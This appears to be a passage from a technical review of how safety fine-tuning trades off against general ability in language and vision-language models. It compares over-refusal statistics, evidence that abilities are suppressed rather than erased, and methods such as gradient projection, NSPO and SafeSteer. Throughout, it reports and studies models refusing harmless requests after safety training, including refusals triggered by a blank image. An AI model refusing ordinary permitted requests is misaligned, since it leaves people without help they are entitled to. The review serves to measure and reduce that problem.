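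The harmless examples also had to match the form of the request. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the safety examples, harmful and harmless, that called for answers in words, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%. When they removed the harmless look-alikes of both forms, the model refused every harmless grounding request in a test of social bias.

For comparison, they cite another study in which VLGuard raised refusals on MOSSBench from 21.0% to 95.0%. That study used a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, and the models behind the two sets of results weren't matched for safety. The harmless examples may therefore explain only part of the difference.

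### Why standard visual tests miss most of the loss

Like general text tests, standard visual tests contain few requests that tend to provoke refusals. After VLGuard training, InternVL2.5's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose by 82 points, but its score on MMStar fell by 1.1 points. If 1% of a test's questions resemble those in MOSSBench, an 82-point rise in refusals of those questions can lower the overall score by at most 0.82 points.

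Visual tests can also miss the problem because their questions rarely start with the words that trigger refusals. After LLaVA-1.5-7B learned to refuse requests that began with "Share", its accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about photographs, fell only from 78.5% to 78.2%. Across the four visual tests that Chen, Yao and colleagues used, the model trained to refuse averaged 64.3% and the RMU model 62.9%. A developer comparing only these scores would have chosen the model trained to refuse, even though it refused far more harmless requests.

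After LLaVA-CoT learned from the outside model's reasoning, its average on five visual tests fell only from 61.5% to 61.1%. But its VQAv2 score fell by 11.6 points, while its score on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, rose by 17.2. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, so a more cautious model may score higher on it. Without VizWiz, the average falls from 66.3% to 61.5%.

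Standard tests detect over-refusal once it spreads to ordinary images, as it did in Qwen2-VL. But a model whose scores drop only slightly on these tests may still refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so those requests need to be tested separately.

### How much over-refusal a deployer might accept

MOSSBench consists of requests that tend to provoke refusals, so a model's refusal rate on it does not predict how often the model will refuse ordinary users. A company deploying a model needs to know how many of its own users' requests are of this kind, how many of those are harmful, and how bad it would be to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

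*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between refusing unsafe requests and answering borderline ones, using 8,187 requests that combine an image with text. It classes a request as borderline if it touches on a harmful subject without a harmful aim, such as a question about mixtures in a chemistry textbook. A model should answer these requests with some care. When instructed to be harmless, Gemini-1.5, an older Google model, refused 62.4% of borderline requests and 90.8% of unsafe ones. When instructed to be helpful, it refused 10.4% of borderline requests and 53.9% of unsafe ones.

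The choice between these two settings depends on p, the share of sensitive requests that are actually harmful. The stricter setting prevents 0.369p harmful answers per sensitive request, but adds 0.520(1 − p) unnecessary refusals. It is the better choice only if a harmful answer is at least this many times as bad as an unnecessary refusal:

0.520(1 − p) / 0.369p

| Share of sensitive requests that are harmful | How many times worse a harmful answer must be |
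|---|---|
| 1% | 140 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 50% | 1.4 |

A deployer could reasonably judge a harmful answer about weapons to be thousands of times worse than refusing a harmless question, and so accept many unnecessary refusals on that subject. The same refusal rate would probably be hard to justify for questions about hateful memes on a service for history teachers. A single threshold for every subject is therefore likely to be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

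Instructions do not reliably set that threshold. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the helpful instruction made both kinds of mistake more common, raising refusals of borderline requests from 23.4% to 30.7% and lowering refusals of unsafe ones from 71.2% to 57.5%. Shayegani and colleagues found that a safety instruction letting Qwen3-VL-8B refuse by returning placeholder coordinates raised its average over-refusal from 3.6% to 19.4%, compared with about 7% after their fine-tuning. Even with the instruction, the model refused far fewer harmful grounding requests than the fine-tuned versions did.

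Deployers should include images when they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of harmless but risky-sounding requests sent as text alone, and 74.1% of the same requests sent with a blank image.

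## Whether abilities are erased or only suppressed

A lower score after alignment fine-tuning may mean that training erased an ability, so the weights no longer hold what the model needs to answer. It may also mean that training only suppressed the ability, so the model could still answer but refuses or formats its answer in a way the test can't score.

| | If the ability is suppressed | If the ability is erased |
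|---|---|---|
| Typical failures | Refusals, blank answers, unreadable answers | Readable but wrong answers |
| Multiple-choice scores | Can fall far below guessing | Fall to about the level of guessing |
| Solved examples in the prompt, or brief retraining | Restore most of the score | Help little |
| Measurements inside the network | Still find the knowledge | No longer find it |

A model can also suffer from both problems at once.

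### Scores below the level of guessing

A model that has lost an ability can still guess, so it should get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. A much lower score means that something else has gone wrong. One can write any score as a product:

score = (share of answers the test can read) × (accuracy of the readable answers)

If the readable answers are at least as accurate as guesses, dividing the score by the guessing rate gives the largest share of answers that could have been readable. The table shows this maximum for three results from earlier sections. MME is the yes-or-no test that Lee and colleagues gave to a vision-language model after safety SFT. The other two scores come from the reasoning model s1.1-7B, which Xie and colleagues trained on the R1-ACT safety dataset.

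| Test | Guessing | Before safety training | After | Largest possible share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (two options) | 50% | 61.2% | 2.0% | 4% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | about 10% | 28.7% | 4.3% | 43% |
| GPQA (four options) | 25% | 39.9% | 24.7% | 99% |

The MME result is the clearest. The model got 98% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, which it could have done with readable answers only if it could identify nearly all the right ones. At least 96% of its answers must therefore have been something other than a usable "yes" or "no". The model could evidently still process images, since its scores on the two other visual tests fell only slightly.

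Lee and colleagues extracted an answer from each response and counted exact matches, so a refusal scored zero. Their published examples include refusals, such as one where the safety-trained model was asked how a landscape with a mountain and a beach had formed and replied only that it could not assist. They don't publish its MME responses, though, and wordy answers could also have failed an exact match. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when the whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only its beginning did. In either case, the MME score is not evidence that the model lost visual ability.

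MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a model that guessed would almost never score as low as 4.3%. The model may have learned to leave answers blank, because 859 of the 959 examples in R1-ACT end with a fixed closing sentence and an empty answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on a rewritten version of R1-ACT that kept the empty answers scored 18.9%. A model trained on rewritten STAR-1 data, which contains full answers, scored only 7.6%.

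MMLU-Pro may have missed many of s1.1-7B's answers even before safety training. The model scored half as much on the test as the Qwen model it was made from, which scored 57.4%. Reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's general knowledge while raising its GPQA score from 23.7% to 39.9%. Xie and colleagues capped responses at 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning.

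The GPQA score of 24.7% is harder to interpret. The model could have lost the relevant knowledge, or its reasoning could have stopped helping it choose an answer, but it would also get this score if it left 38% of its answers blank and was otherwise as accurate as before. Training on DirectRefusal gave scores near the guessing rate on both tests, 25.8% on GPQA and 11.5% on MMLU-Pro, which fits lost knowledge or broken reasoning somewhat better than blank answers do. That model still solved 26.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where guessing hardly ever works, so it kept some ability to reason.

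A score near the guessing rate can also be an artefact of the test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same Qwen3-14B weights in several ways on MMLU, which has four options per question. Comparing the probabilities of the options after five solved examples gave 75.80%, while taking the most probable letter at the first position of a chat response gave 21.10%. A score near guessing therefore doesn't prove that an ability has gone, though a score far below guessing is good evidence of refusals or unreadable answers. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) publishes the share of readable answers beside each accuracy score, which makes it much easier to tell these failures from a lost ability.

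### Ten examples that switch on refusal

The evidence of suppression is strongest for safety itself. The Qwen model on which s1.1-7B is based gave safe responses to 82.8% of harmful requests, but reasoning training reduced this to 38.3%. Xie and colleagues then trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each of their three safety datasets. The table compares the results with those from training on the full datasets. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused; s1.1-7B refused none before safety training.

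| Dataset | Safe responses, ten examples | Safe responses, full dataset | Harmless prompts refused, ten examples | Harmless prompts refused, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3 | 99.5 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 88.4 | 98.4 | 56.2 | 18.8 |

Ten examples are too few to teach a model what makes hundreds of different requests harmful. The model must already have represented much of this without acting on it, and the examples reconnected those representations to refusal. Xie and colleagues describe safety training as activating latent knowledge.

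The last two columns call for caution because the models trained on ten examples refused about half or more of the harmless prompts. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful, while the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones. The model trained on the full dataset refused far fewer harmless prompts. A few examples seem to be enough to make a model refuse, but it needs more varied data to learn when to refuse.

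Other studies have restored safety with as little effort. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat that had lost its safety training. Ten refusals written by the original model raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough to reverse the damage from 5,000. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models usually returned to safe behaviour, without retraining, after an intervention in the first one to three steps of their reasoning.

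None of this shows that lost reasoning is as easy to recover as refusal. A refusal is a short, simple behaviour that these models had already learned, while a mathematics problem may need hundreds of correct steps. Xie and colleagues give no reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples. In their experiment with different amounts of DirectRefusal data, reasoning accuracy had hardly fallen after 100 examples and collapsed only with several hundred, so much of the damage may come from continuing to train long after the model has learned to refuse. Testing the ten-example models on mathematics would be an easy way to check.

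### Restoring lost knowledge

The best-controlled recovery experiments use invented facts, so researchers know exactly what a model has learned. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

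To find out whether the facts were still there, researchers briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so it couldn't have taught the model the answers. Even at the end of training on the new people, when measured accuracy was about 20%, this retraining restored it to 96%, which shows that nearly all the apparent forgetting was suppression.

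Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so many facts can disappear and return together. For each old fact, they split the change in the model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

change for one fact = change shared by all old facts + change specific to that fact

Suppose a model scores the right answer, "Boston", at 5, the next-best old answer at 3 and the best new answer at 1. Training on new facts then adds 6 to the score of every new answer, whatever the question. The best new answer now scores 7, so the model chooses it, although "Boston" still scores higher than all the other old answers. Subtracting the 6 restores the right answer. If training also lowers the score of "Boston" from 5 to 2, the model has lost that fact, and the subtraction no longer helps because the next-best old answer still scores 3.

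In a model trained on invented biographies, the shared change accounted for the sudden collapse, and subtracting it left only a slow decline. Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. When it learned facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on them. When it learned about real products instead, its recall never recovered. In both cases, deleting the largest component of each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while deleting a random component of the same size had no effect.

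Palit and colleagues did not study refusals, but their account probably applies to refusal training too. A shared change arises when the new answers all fall within a narrow range of what the model could say, and a dataset of stock refusals is an extreme case. Training on it could push every response towards an apology and hide many unrelated abilities at once.

Changing the prompt can also bring abilities back. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) restored performance on old tasks by supplying a correct line of reasoning, or by adding irrelevant text before or after the instructions. The result with irrelevant text is better evidence that the abilities were only suppressed, because a correct line of reasoning may give away most of the answer.

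The InstructGPT results contain a rough version of the same test for alignment fine-tuning. On DROP, plain RLHF lowered the largest model's score by 14.5 points when the prompt had no solved examples and by 7.5 points when it had a few. About half of the loss disappeared once the prompt showed what kind of answer was required. Solved examples did not remove the large loss on SQuADv2.

A third way to restore abilities is to edit the weights. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks and tested each version on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points. They then split each matrix of weight changes into components and deleted the small ones, which they regard as noise from training. On average, this repaired 81% of the damage, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks.

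This is weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem, because deleting part of a weight change restores part of the original weights, which could bring back an ability that fine-tuning had erased. Averaging the old and new weights repaired 76% of the damage, though it lost more of fine-tuning's improvements on other benchmarks. The experiment does show that most of the damage was unnecessary for learning the new tasks. The same caution applies to the edit that Palit and colleagues made to OLMo 2, but not to the retraining test, which never used the old weights.

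### Damage to circuits

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how SFT and reinforcement learning changed the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when it learned to answer science questions. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that mattered, they replaced heads' outputs with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and searched for a small set of replacements that changed the answer to match.

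The original model's circuit had 297 heads, just over half of the total. After SFT, 52% of those heads were still in the circuit, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that SFT overwrites parts of the original circuit, while reinforcement learning mostly reuses it. The reinforcement-learning model kept more of the circuit even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence, which is another exception to the rule that KL divergence predicts forgetting.

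The circuit after SFT contained about 265 heads, or 46% of the total, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit's heads. The actual overlap was 52%, barely higher than chance. SFT may have rebuilt the circuit almost completely, or the search may pick a rather different set of heads each time. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show which. After reinforcement learning, the overlap was 68%, well above the 51% expected by chance.

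The paper describes reinforcement learning as starting from the model that had already been through SFT. If so, some heads that SFT had removed from the circuit came back without any training on old tasks. This would be surprising if SFT had destroyed them, so it could be evidence of suppression. However, the paper also plots both methods as starting from the original circuit, so the order is not entirely clear.

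The study can't establish what safety training does, because it tests one small model, uses no safety data, and traces the circuit for science questions rather than for the abilities the model lost. An attention head can also leave a circuit without the model losing the knowledge, because other heads may take over its function.

### Changes to the first few tokens

The shallow-alignment hypothesis holds that alignment fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Once a response begins with "I'm sorry", the rest is by far most likely to be a refusal, so training can produce refusals by changing little more than the opening. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses this idea to explain why models can lose abilities suddenly and recover them quickly, since a small change at the start of a response is easy to make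 and reverse.

If the hypothesis is right, a model's score may drop sharply with almost no loss of ability. Suppose a model answers 70% of test questions correctly, and safety training then makes it respond to 90% of the questions with an apology instead of an answer. Its score falls to 7%, although it is still right on 70% of the questions it answers.

Some direct evidence supports the hypothesis, including Fu and colleagues' finding that an instruction to refuse mainly affects the first ten tokens. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, starting each response with a refusal phrase made models that had become unsafe much less likely to give harmful answers. The paper takes this as a sign that they still had the relevant safety knowledge. But the same opening would probably make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the experiment is better evidence that the first few words strongly influence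 the rest of a response than that the models still knew what was harmful.

The hypothesis fits refusals better than it fits mistakes in the middle of a long calculation. DirectRefusal may be an exception, because it trains a model to stop reasoning after one sentence. The broader idea is that safety training changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a hypothesis about particular models.

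### Which losses fit which explanation

Suppression best explains the largest losses. The collapse on MME must be almost entirely due to refusals or unusable answers, and at least half of the responses on MMLU-Pro after R1-ACT training must also have been refusals or unusable. Refusals of harmless requests, including those that a blank image can trigger, are suppression by definition. The safety that models lose in later training also seems to be mostly suppressed, since ten examples can restore much of it.

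Erasure is more plausible for smaller losses that appear in readable answers. InstructGPT's small drop on HellaSwag, for example, can't come from refusals or formatting. The slow loss of individual facts that Palit and colleagues measured is also real forgetting. The losses in reasoning after training on short refusals remain unexplained. Prompting such a model with a few solved problems, or briefly retraining it on mathematics that isn't in the test, would show how much of its ability survives.

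Whether an ability is erased or only suppressed determines which remedies can work. An erased ability is hard to replace, so developers need to prevent the loss during training, for example by limiting changes to important weights or by mixing in general data. Limiting weight changes may do little against suppression, because training on ten examples is enough to make a model refuse half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. To restore a suppressed ability, developers need to correct the form of the answers and use harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to correct the decision to refuse. They can do this after training, without access to the original model or its data.

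## Whether training methods can remove the trade-off

Model averaging, mixing in general data and rewriting safety examples in the model's own words all reduce the alignment tax, but none reliably removes it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried more targeted methods. Some constrain each training step so that it can't harm general ability, some train only part of the network, and others change the signal the model learns from. Several of these researchers claim that their method removes all or nearly all of the tax.

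### Removing the harmful part of each step

Gradient projection starts from the conflict between the safety gradient and the general gradient. It removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general one:

g_projected = g_safety − (g_safety · u) u

Here u is the general gradient scaled to length 1. In the earlier example with two weights, the general gradient was (1, 0) and the safety gradient was (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so projection gives

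(−0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6)(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

In the earlier example, projection gives the same step as adding 0.6 of the general gradient. That step left the general loss unchanged but lowered the safety loss by 0.064 instead of 0.1. Projection calculates the right amount to add at each step.

Projection removes the first-order harm to general ability but gives up 36% of the first-order safety gain. That share is the square of the cosine of the angle between the gradients, (−0.6)² = 0.36. Projection would give up very little of the safety gain if the gradients were almost perpendicular, and all of it if they pointed in opposite directions.

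Sun, Zhang and colleagues use this rule in their method, orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA). General ability has many parts, so they protect more than one gradient. For DPO, they computed one gradient on 200 examples about helpfulness and another on 200 about truthfulness, then removed the part of the safety gradient that lay along either. They recomputed the helpfulness and truthfulness gradients every five steps.

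Their best-matched comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on safety data with SFT and then DPO. The table averages the individual scores they report.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Four safety tests | Six general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| The same, with general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| The same, with weights averaged | 77.6 | 54.5 |
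| The same, with LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| The same, with gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |

Projection recovered 3.2 of the 5.1 points that ordinary training lost, with almost no loss of safety. Most of the recovery was on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. The score there returned to within half a point of the original. The MMLU score, however, was 1.5 points lower than after ordinary training.

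In other runs, projection reduced safety more. With DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the general average from 40.4 to 49.2, almost exactly the model's starting score, but lowered the StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9. DPO with LoRA scored about the same on StrongReject (87.4) but averaged 46.6 on the general tests, 2.6 points below projection.

### Protecting the outputs of each layer

Null-space policy optimisation (NSPO), which *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, protects the outputs of the network's layers instead of a loss. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. One first runs general text through the model and collects the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If training then changes the weights by an amount Δ for which ΔK = 0,

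(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer gives the same outputs for that text as before. For example, if the second of a layer's two inputs is always zero for general text, training can change the weight on that input without affecting general text. It can still change the response to harmful requests for which the second input is not zero.

In real layers, general text rarely leaves any input direction completely unused. The paper therefore ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model, looked for directions in which the inputs were very small, and restricted each training step to those directions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded responses that a safety classifier labelled safe, with no KL penalty. Raising the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 left fewer directions available for training, and the models kept more ability but became less safe.

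The table shows averages for the paper's seven safety tests and seven ability tests. BFPO, the competing method with the best ability results, trains on preferences about both helpfulness and safety.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, ability | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety preferences | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
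| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

On these figures, NSPO made both models safer than BFPO did and lost at most about half a point of ability. Much of the improvement came from SORRY-Bench, where the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 41.9% to 19.5%.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) later reran NSPO on four models and reported much less favourable results. Average attack success fell from 2.87% to 1.18% on Qwen3-4B, but it rose from 4.59% to 4.68% on Qwen2.5-7B and did not fall on either Llama model. The two papers used different judges for most tests. Their baselines also differed, as *SafeSteer* measured Qwen2.5-7B's attack success on SORRY-Bench as only 19.3% before any training. NSPO did preserve ability in the rerun, but a method can do this easily if it hardly changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

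### Whether the protection lasts

A projection that protects general ability at the start of training may stop working as the weights change. Suppose the general loss is θ₁ + ½θ₂², both weights start at zero, and the safety gradient is always (−0.6, 0.8). The general gradient starts at (1, 0), so the projected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). Ten steps of size 0.1 with this projection move θ₂ to −0.8 and raise the general loss by 0.32, although every step is perpendicular to the original general gradient. Recomputing the general gradient before each step limits the rise to about 0.017, but the safety loss then falls by 0.37 instead of 0.64.

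Sun, Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. They measured factual accuracy with SimpleQA, which consists of short, very difficult questions. The model scored 3.33 before safety training and 3.35 after training with gradients recomputed every five steps. When they computed the gradients only once, it scored 1.50, about the same as without projection (1.57). However, its MMLU score was two points higher with the fixed gradients.

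Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this kind of failure is built into gradient descent. Their argument is about the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning on harmless tasks erodes safety. They assume that safety depends on a small number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, and that the new task's gradient g is at first almost perpendicular to them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

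−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

The first term avoids the sensitive directions. The second comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, which turns the path during training, and it can point into those directions. When it does, the distance moved in them grows as t². The damage grows as the square of that distance, and therefore as t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

The theorem covers only early training in cases where the curvature turns the path towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues tested a related prediction on two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. With full fine-tuning, a measure of overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, but the relationship was not as clear with LoRA.

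The mathematical argument does not depend on the sensitive directions concerning safety, so it could also apply to general ability during safety training, though Springer and colleagues did not test that case. A projection at every step would block the drift they describe as long as the sensitive directions stayed the same, but those directions may change during training. Springer and colleagues say that projections must be updated continuously to follow them, which OGPSA does approximately and NSPO does not.

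NSPO may need to update its projection less than it seems. If every layer gave exactly the same outputs for the general examples, the next layer's inputs would also stay the same, and the original projection would remain correct for those examples. In practice, the examples still make slight use of the directions in which NSPO allows changes, so small errors can build up. The projection also does not protect text unlike the examples.

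### Training only some attention heads

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the most vulnerable parts of the network alone. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, look for these parts among the attention heads. Before any safety training, they give each head a conflict score:

score = ½ (1 − cos) × exp(rank_general − rank_safety)

Here cos is the cosine between the head's safety gradient and its general gradient. The head's general rank, from 0 to 1, shows how much switching it off changes general accuracy, compared with other heads. Its safety rank is the same measure for refusals. If the cosine is −0.6, the first factor is 0.8, so a head with a general rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.3 scores 0.8 × e^0.6 = 1.46. With the ranks swapped, it scores 0.44 and is a much better candidate for safety training.

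Cai and colleagues calculated the scores with 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, changing all heads, a random quarter, the quarter with the highest scores or the quarter with the lowest. They always used LoRA and changed only one weight matrix per head. Each cell below gives MMLU accuracy, the average of four ability tests including MMLU, and the average share of harmful prompts the model resisted, in that order.

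| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 / 66.1 / 67.2 | 68.6 / 76.9 / 57.3 | 47.0 / 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 46.3 / 36.8 / 90.6 | 67.8 / 49.9 / 88.7 | 38.5 / 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 52.6 / 57.8 / 94.4 | 67.4 / 70.5 / 78.6 | 43.4 / 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest conflict | 48.5 / 56.0 / 91.8 | 65.7 / 54.8 / 77.3 | 27.8 / 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest conflict | 55.7 / 61.3 / 92.6 | 68.3 / 73.3 / 81.5 | 47.6 / 32.5 / 65.1 |

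On Llama, training only the low-conflict heads gave MMLU accuracy more than nine points higher than training all heads, and the model was slightly safer. But most of the overall benefit came from training fewer heads, since training a random quarter recovered 21 of the 25 points of average ability that training the low-conflict quarter recovered. On Qwen and Mistral, training only the low-conflict heads left the model seven or eight points less safe than training all heads, so part of the ability it preserved may reflect weaker safety training.

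The diagnosis is informative, since the high-conflict heads did much more damage than the low-conflict ones in all three models. The strongest evidence comes from a comparison with PCGrad, an older form of gradient projection. On Llama, PCGrad with all heads gave an average ability of 59.7 and a safety score of 89.8. Using it on the low-conflict heads alone raised ability to 64.8, leaving a tax of only 1.3 points, while safety was almost unchanged at 89.7.

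Some of the lost ability was probably only suppressed. Training all heads cut Llama's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 87.4% to 20.8%. Cai and colleagues give examples in which such a model wrote only a final number, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training fewer heads may have preserved the model's tendency to show its steps more than its knowledge of mathematics.

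### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models tend to continue whatever line of thought they begin. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by making models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The safety scores of four DeepSeek models fell by an average of 36%.

Their method, RECAP, uses such flawed openings in training. For half of the harmful requests, the researchers insert the start of an unsafe line of reasoning. For harmless requests that look harmful, they insert overcautious reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and training does not reinforce the inserted words. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the model must recognise the mistake and change course to earn a high reward.

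The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no inserted reasoning. The strongest baseline used DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the same data without the flawed openings. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama.

| Test | Before | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
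| Safety on StrongReject | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Safety on WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless XSTest requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

RECAP made the model much safer without lowering any of these scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning also preserved most of the mathematics, so the flawed openings helped mainly with jailbreaks and over-refusal. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based model showed a similar pattern. Its safety on WildJailbreak rose from 34.4% to 91.7% with RECAP and to 77.6% with DAPO. Its helpfulness on XSTest hardly changed with either method.

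Further experiments suggest that the model learns to recover from mistakes. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning, the model became less safe than with DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Inserting flawed reasoning for every harmful request also worked less well than inserting it for half of them, because the model then never practised starting safely on its own.

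### Correcting only fifty tokens

SafeSteer limits safety training to a small part of the model's vocabulary. Li, An and colleagues first make a teacher by adding a refusal direction to the hidden states of a copy of the model, which then refuses almost everything. They compare the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's and pick the 50 tokens that the refusal direction promotes most consistently. When they looked only at the first token of each response, the list contained words such as "Sorry". When they extended the comparison to seven tokens, it also included words such as "illegal" and "harmful".

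The model being trained then writes its own responses to 100 harmful requests. At each token, training lowers the sum

Σ p_student ln(p_student / p_teacher)

over the 50 chosen tokens only. This resembles the KL divergence, but the probabilities of 50 tokens don't add up to 1, which changes where training stops. Each term is lowest when the student's probability is 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, the sum pushes the student only to about 33%. This may help explain why the method is gentle. When Li, An and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success fell further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but its average ability also fell by three points.

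Each cell in the table gives average attack success on seven safety tests, then average ability on five general tests.

| Model | Before | BFPO | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 / 71.7 | 1.14 / 71.5 | 0.91 / 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 / 68.9 | 3.75 / 69.5 | 1.48 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 / 63.6 | 5.34 / 63.1 | 4.06 / 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 / 63.6 | 2.49 / 63.0 | 3.54 / 63.2 |

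SafeSteer cut the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B by two-thirds with no loss of average ability. But it barely improved safety on Llama-3-8B, where a rival method, BFPO, reached a lower attack success rate with almost the same ability. On Llama-3.2-3B, another rival, MoCAN, reduced attack success to 2.74% but lost nearly six points of ability.

Restricting the tokens helped preserve ability. When Li, An and colleagues trained on the whole vocabulary instead, the average score on a mathematics test and a programming test fell from 44.9% to 41.1% on Llama-3.2-3B. On the two Qwen models, the difference was less than one percentage point.

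### Rewarding several aspects of safety

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues) replaces a single safety reward with four. The model is rewarded for assessing the request in its reasoning, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe, useful advice. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores, using guidelines that another language model writes for each request.

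*SAVeR²* also trains on mathematics, programming and general questions, and projects the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In the two-weight model, a safety gradient of (0.6, 0.8) would also improve general ability, so *SAVeR²* would leave it unchanged, while OGPSA would still reduce it to (0, 0.8).

For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The safest baseline, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method with one safety reward, reached 83.5 on safety and 62.1 on ability. The 0.7-point fall in average ability includes a larger fall in programming, from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, which counts against the paper's claim of "effectively eliminating the safety tax".

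Projection itself made only a modest contribution. Without it, the model's score fell from 33.7 to 32.5 on LiveCodeBench and from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500. Its mathematical guarantee covers only first-order effects, and the paper's bound on the total loss still contains second-order terms that add up over training.

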